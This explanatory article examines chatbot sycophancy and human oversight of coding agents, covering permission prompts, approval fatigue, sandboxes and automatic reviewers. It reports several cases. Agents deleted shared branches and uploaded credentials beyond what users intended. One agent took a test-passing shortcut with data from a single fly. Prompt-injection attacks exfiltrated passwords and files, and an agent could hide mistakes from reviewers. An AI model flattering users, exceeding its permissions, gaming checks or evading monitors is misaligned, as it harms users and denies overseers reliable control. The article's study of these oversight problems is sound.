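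Users can reward harmful influence with their approval, at least in the short term, and a model trained on that approval can learn to exploit this. Neither study shows that a commercial chatbot has learned to change its users *because* they then rate it more highly. People may enjoy being agreed with, and the influence may be a side effect. The result for the user can be much the same either way, but the difference matters to the developer because a model that has learned to look for persuadable people will be harder to detect than one that flatters everybody.

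The choice rule can't represent this problem because it treats r as fixed while the system operates. A Kyoto household that stopped responding to appeals to save electricity had also changed under the influence of the system measuring it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) tries to model such changes mathematically. It compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when it can alter the preferences it serves. Each either allows influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. For example, an AI that honours only a person's original preferences would have to ignore anything the person learns from it.

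### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch. It said it would stop a launch on its testers' judgment even when trials with users looked good, which would give the testers a power they had lacked in April. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would use training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

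Developers now generally rely less on raters alone. According to Sharma and colleagues, they often also train models on examples generated from a written statement of how the model should behave, although human feedback remains central. When the *Science* study appeared in March, OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

The results so far are modest. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. That is better than many people feared, but sycophancy hasn't declined either. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released well after the GPT-4o episode, was still only 59.6 percent accurate when Naveed and Fain pressured it.

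Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief. In the example with 60 percent of raters, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the bias without changing what else the model learned from them. They proved that this is the smallest change that stops training from making sycophancy worse, but they haven't trained a model with it. The software would also need to recognise agreement reliably and determine whether the user is wrong, which is easy for a historical date and very hard for a quarrel between friends.

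A simpler remedy already works on factual questions. Naveed and Fain raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points by telling the model to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Any developer could add such an instruction, but user satisfaction scores would probably fall.

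## Coding agents that ask for approval

Bad advice from a chatbot has no effect until a person acts on it, but a *coding agent* acts by itself. The user describes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and a language model plans the steps. The agent then reads files, edits them, runs commands on the user's computer, checks the results and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known coding agents.

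Some of those commands can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster. Both agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's.

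Developers guard against this by making the agent stop and ask. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that, by default, Claude Code could read files but needed permission to change them or run most commands. The user sees the command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. The user is therefore both operator and reviewer. The human variable is the chance that the user spots a dangerous command, and the design works only if that chance stays high throughout the day.

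### Eight hours of prompts

If a coding agent makes 1,000 approval requests in a day and the user spends 30 seconds reading each one, the reading takes eight hours and 20 minutes. That leaves no time in a normal workday for the task the user wanted help with.

A thousand approvals is a lot for one day, though someone running several agents at once could reach it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the usual load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, two hundred would take an hour and 40 minutes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed within limits where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody, taking six hours in total at the same 30 seconds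 each.

Approval requests take time to read. They also make the agent wait for an answer, so a user can't give it a large task and go to lunch.

### How users respond

Most users say yes. Anthropic first reported that they accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 its figure was 97 percent.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar language, which in effect allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

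Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed, and found that experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt the agent more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

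Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and move from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful watching. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it probably gave up earlier. Anthropic was more cautious three months later in *How we contain Claude across products*. It called this kind of supervision fallible, because the user must have the skill and attention to notice that the agent has gone off course, and expected it to work less well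 as people run many agents at once.

### What a high approval rate shows

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't show whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two users each refuse 30. The careful user refuses all 10 dangerous requests, plus 20 harmless ones to be safe. The careless user refuses 30 at random and will usually stop none of the dangerous ones.

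In OpenAI's example, an automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests, or 99 percent. If nearly all requests are harmless, a good reviewer should approve nearly all of them. To find out whether users are paying attention, a developer has to count how many dangerous requests they refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

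The testers had little to lose because the project was not theirs, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that asks users for approval less often. People who had already clicked through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers to begin with. But even if the 13.6 percent result is off by a wide margin, the prompts would still not be a reliable safeguard.

Users are more critical of plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 percent of the time. This shows that the same people don't approve everything, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a user may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach.

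### Does oversight wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Most requests are routine, so the user starts to answer them by habit. The agent also does the programming, so the user gets less practice and understands the code less well. As a result, the user is less attentive and less skilled when the next dangerous request arrives. Bainbridge described much the same decline in plant operators.

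The argument combines two effects, tiredness within a session and a loss of skill over months, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. Anthropic's testers got worse as they handled more approval prompts, just as Mackworth's clock watchers got worse the longer they watched. But rest restored the clock watchers' attention, and it may restore a programmer's too.

Few of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite as evidence of lasting harm concern coding agents. The Polish colonoscopy study is the most relevant because it measured experts at their real work, although it couldn't rule out other causes. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this "initial evidence", and it falls far short of showing that programmers can no longer spot a bad command. They also cite personal accounts of tedium, including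 a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Although these accounts are good evidence that people dislike the job, they do little to show that people are losing the ability to do it.

The closest evidence is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They had trouble reviewing code they hadn't written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some also assumed that the agent would do what its plan said. These shortcuts are risky, but a single round of interviews can't show whether the developers had become worse at their work.

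When programmers lose skill, it is probably more because they hand the programming to an agent than because they approve the results. Someone who used an agent and never reviewed its work would lose at least as much practice. The claim by Mitchell and colleagues that "oversight degrades the overseer" therefore describes the effects of an afternoon of approval prompts well, but is less accurate about the effects over a career.

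They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Anthropic's experienced users had changed how they worked, which is some evidence against this view, but nobody has shown that the new method catches more mistakes.

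### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse. A tired user approves a request without reading it, and the developer records the approval as a success. Training then favours whatever produces approvals, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these encourage the next user to read even less.

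Careless approvals would be a poor training signal, judging by Anthropic's figures. Its testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97 percent of all requests. An agent trained on these approvals would be rewarded almost as often for a dangerous command as for a harmless one. After 50 prompts, testers approved about 95 percent of dangerous commands, which would nearly eliminate the difference. The two groups are not strictly comparable, however.

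Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as possible but don't show that any company trains its coding agents on permission clicks. It is plausible, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings with bad results. A developer can break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right before using those approvals as a reward.

More worryingly, an agent could learn which failures people notice and get approval by keeping its mistakes where nobody looks. It could also learn what an automatic reviewer misses. OpenAI watches for attempts to game its automatic reviewer and stops the agent after repeated refusals.

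### One fly for the whole group

An agent can also go wrong without doing anything a permission prompt would flag. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The research institute Data & Society published their study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in July 2026. Passi is also an author of the two papers discussed above, so the three are not fully independent.

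In one task, an agent received data from videos of fruit flies and had to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. It used one fly's data for all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

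Nothing the agent did was dangerous, so a user could have read every prompt carefully and still missed the mistake. A developer who trusted the test result, as some of Dhanorkar's interviewees did, would also have missed it. The same program could have given a badly wrong answer with another set of flies.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

| Condition | What the user needs | In the fruit fly task |
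|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Knowing that it may take shortcuts that still pass a test |
| Observation | To see and interpret the steps as well as the result | A readable record of which flies it used |
| Control | To direct the work and set limits | Requiring a separate average for each fly |
| Intervention | To stop or correct the agent in time | Rejecting the result before anyone relies on it |

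They argue that developers focus on the fourth, and sometimes the third, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, a pause button is of little use, because the user can't easily tell when to press it.

A complete record of agents' work can take too long to review. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, longer than many people would need to look up the answer.

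The biologists met the four conditions better than most users do. They were there to test agents, knew how the analysis ought to work and had time to investigate a result that looked fine. They still almost accepted the answer, though one laboratory's experience can't show how often such failures happen.

### What each remedy asks of the user

| Remedy | What the user has to do | What can still go wrong |
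|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-chosen questions | Judge a plan, a finished piece of work or a serious step | Harm comes from a step that nobody thought to ask about |
| Limits set in advance | Decide what the agent may reach, and keep this up to date | The agent does damage within the limits |
| Automatic screening | Very little, unless the software keeps refusing | The software allows something dangerous |
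| Deliberate friction | Think harder at each decision | People find it annoying and avoid it |
| Duties on builders and employers | Use the time, records and authority they provide | Companies give priority to speed |

**Choosing questions.** Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that rate held for the 1,000 requests above, asking only about irreversible actions would leave the user with eight questions. The user could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. But Claude classified the actions from limited context, and a program that chooses which questions to ask can miss an important one.

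**Setting limits.** A *sandbox* lets an agent work freely in a restricted area of the computer but requires permission to reach other files or the internet. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. That would reduce 1,000 requests to 160, or 80 minutes of reading. The limits also hold when the user is tired or has been fooled. In an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud passwords. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from the user, so software that checks whether the user wanted an action had no basis for blocking it. Only restricting access to the passwords or the network would have stopped it.

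Sandboxes have gaps too. The sandbox for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, let it contact Anthropic's servers because it needed them to run. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox worked as specified, but its designers had not considered everything that access to the servers made possible.

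In *auto mode*, Anthropic has a second model check each risky action before it runs. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which agents had overstepped. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up" a piece of work, for example, has not necessarily agreed to erase its history. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the software failed to track the user's reasons.

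OpenAI's version stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. OpenAI says it changes the reviewer without giving the agent new permissions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security and would not reliably catch a model deliberately hiding its intentions.

The software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic's testers refused only six of those. Adding the testers' review after the software would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to just 89.6 percent.

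**Adding friction.** Mitchell and colleagues want some decisions to take more effort. A user might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or state an assumption that their approval rests on. They also propose enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to check whether users are still paying attention. An employer could respond to a missed error by giving the user a rest or by disciplining them, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. This remedy requires the most effort from users, who already readily switch off a much simpler prompt.

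**Sharing the duty.** Passi and Singh propose that builders let a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the biology laboratory, this feature might have exposed the single fly in seconds. Employers would have to say who may stop an agent, give that person time and training, and secure access to the records after a failure. These duties are the only remedy in the table for a user who sees a problem but has no time or authority to act on it.

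### The case for asking less

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its own evidence supports this argument. Routine prompts use up attention that people need for the rare serious one, and frequent prompts lead people to turn off the checks completely. Without automatic screening, those users would realistically have no screening.

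Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts. Asking less often would therefore not be enough. The remaining prompts would also have to look different from routine ones and show the user what is at stake, for example that a command will delete a database with no backup.

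The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not clearly ask for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, the sessions came only from people who had agreed to share their data, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

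Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if auto mode refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. For routine work, this is better than a prompt that people approve without reading. It is harder to defend for the rare action that could destroy a company's data, since a screen that stops 89 percent of dangerous commands misses the rest. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
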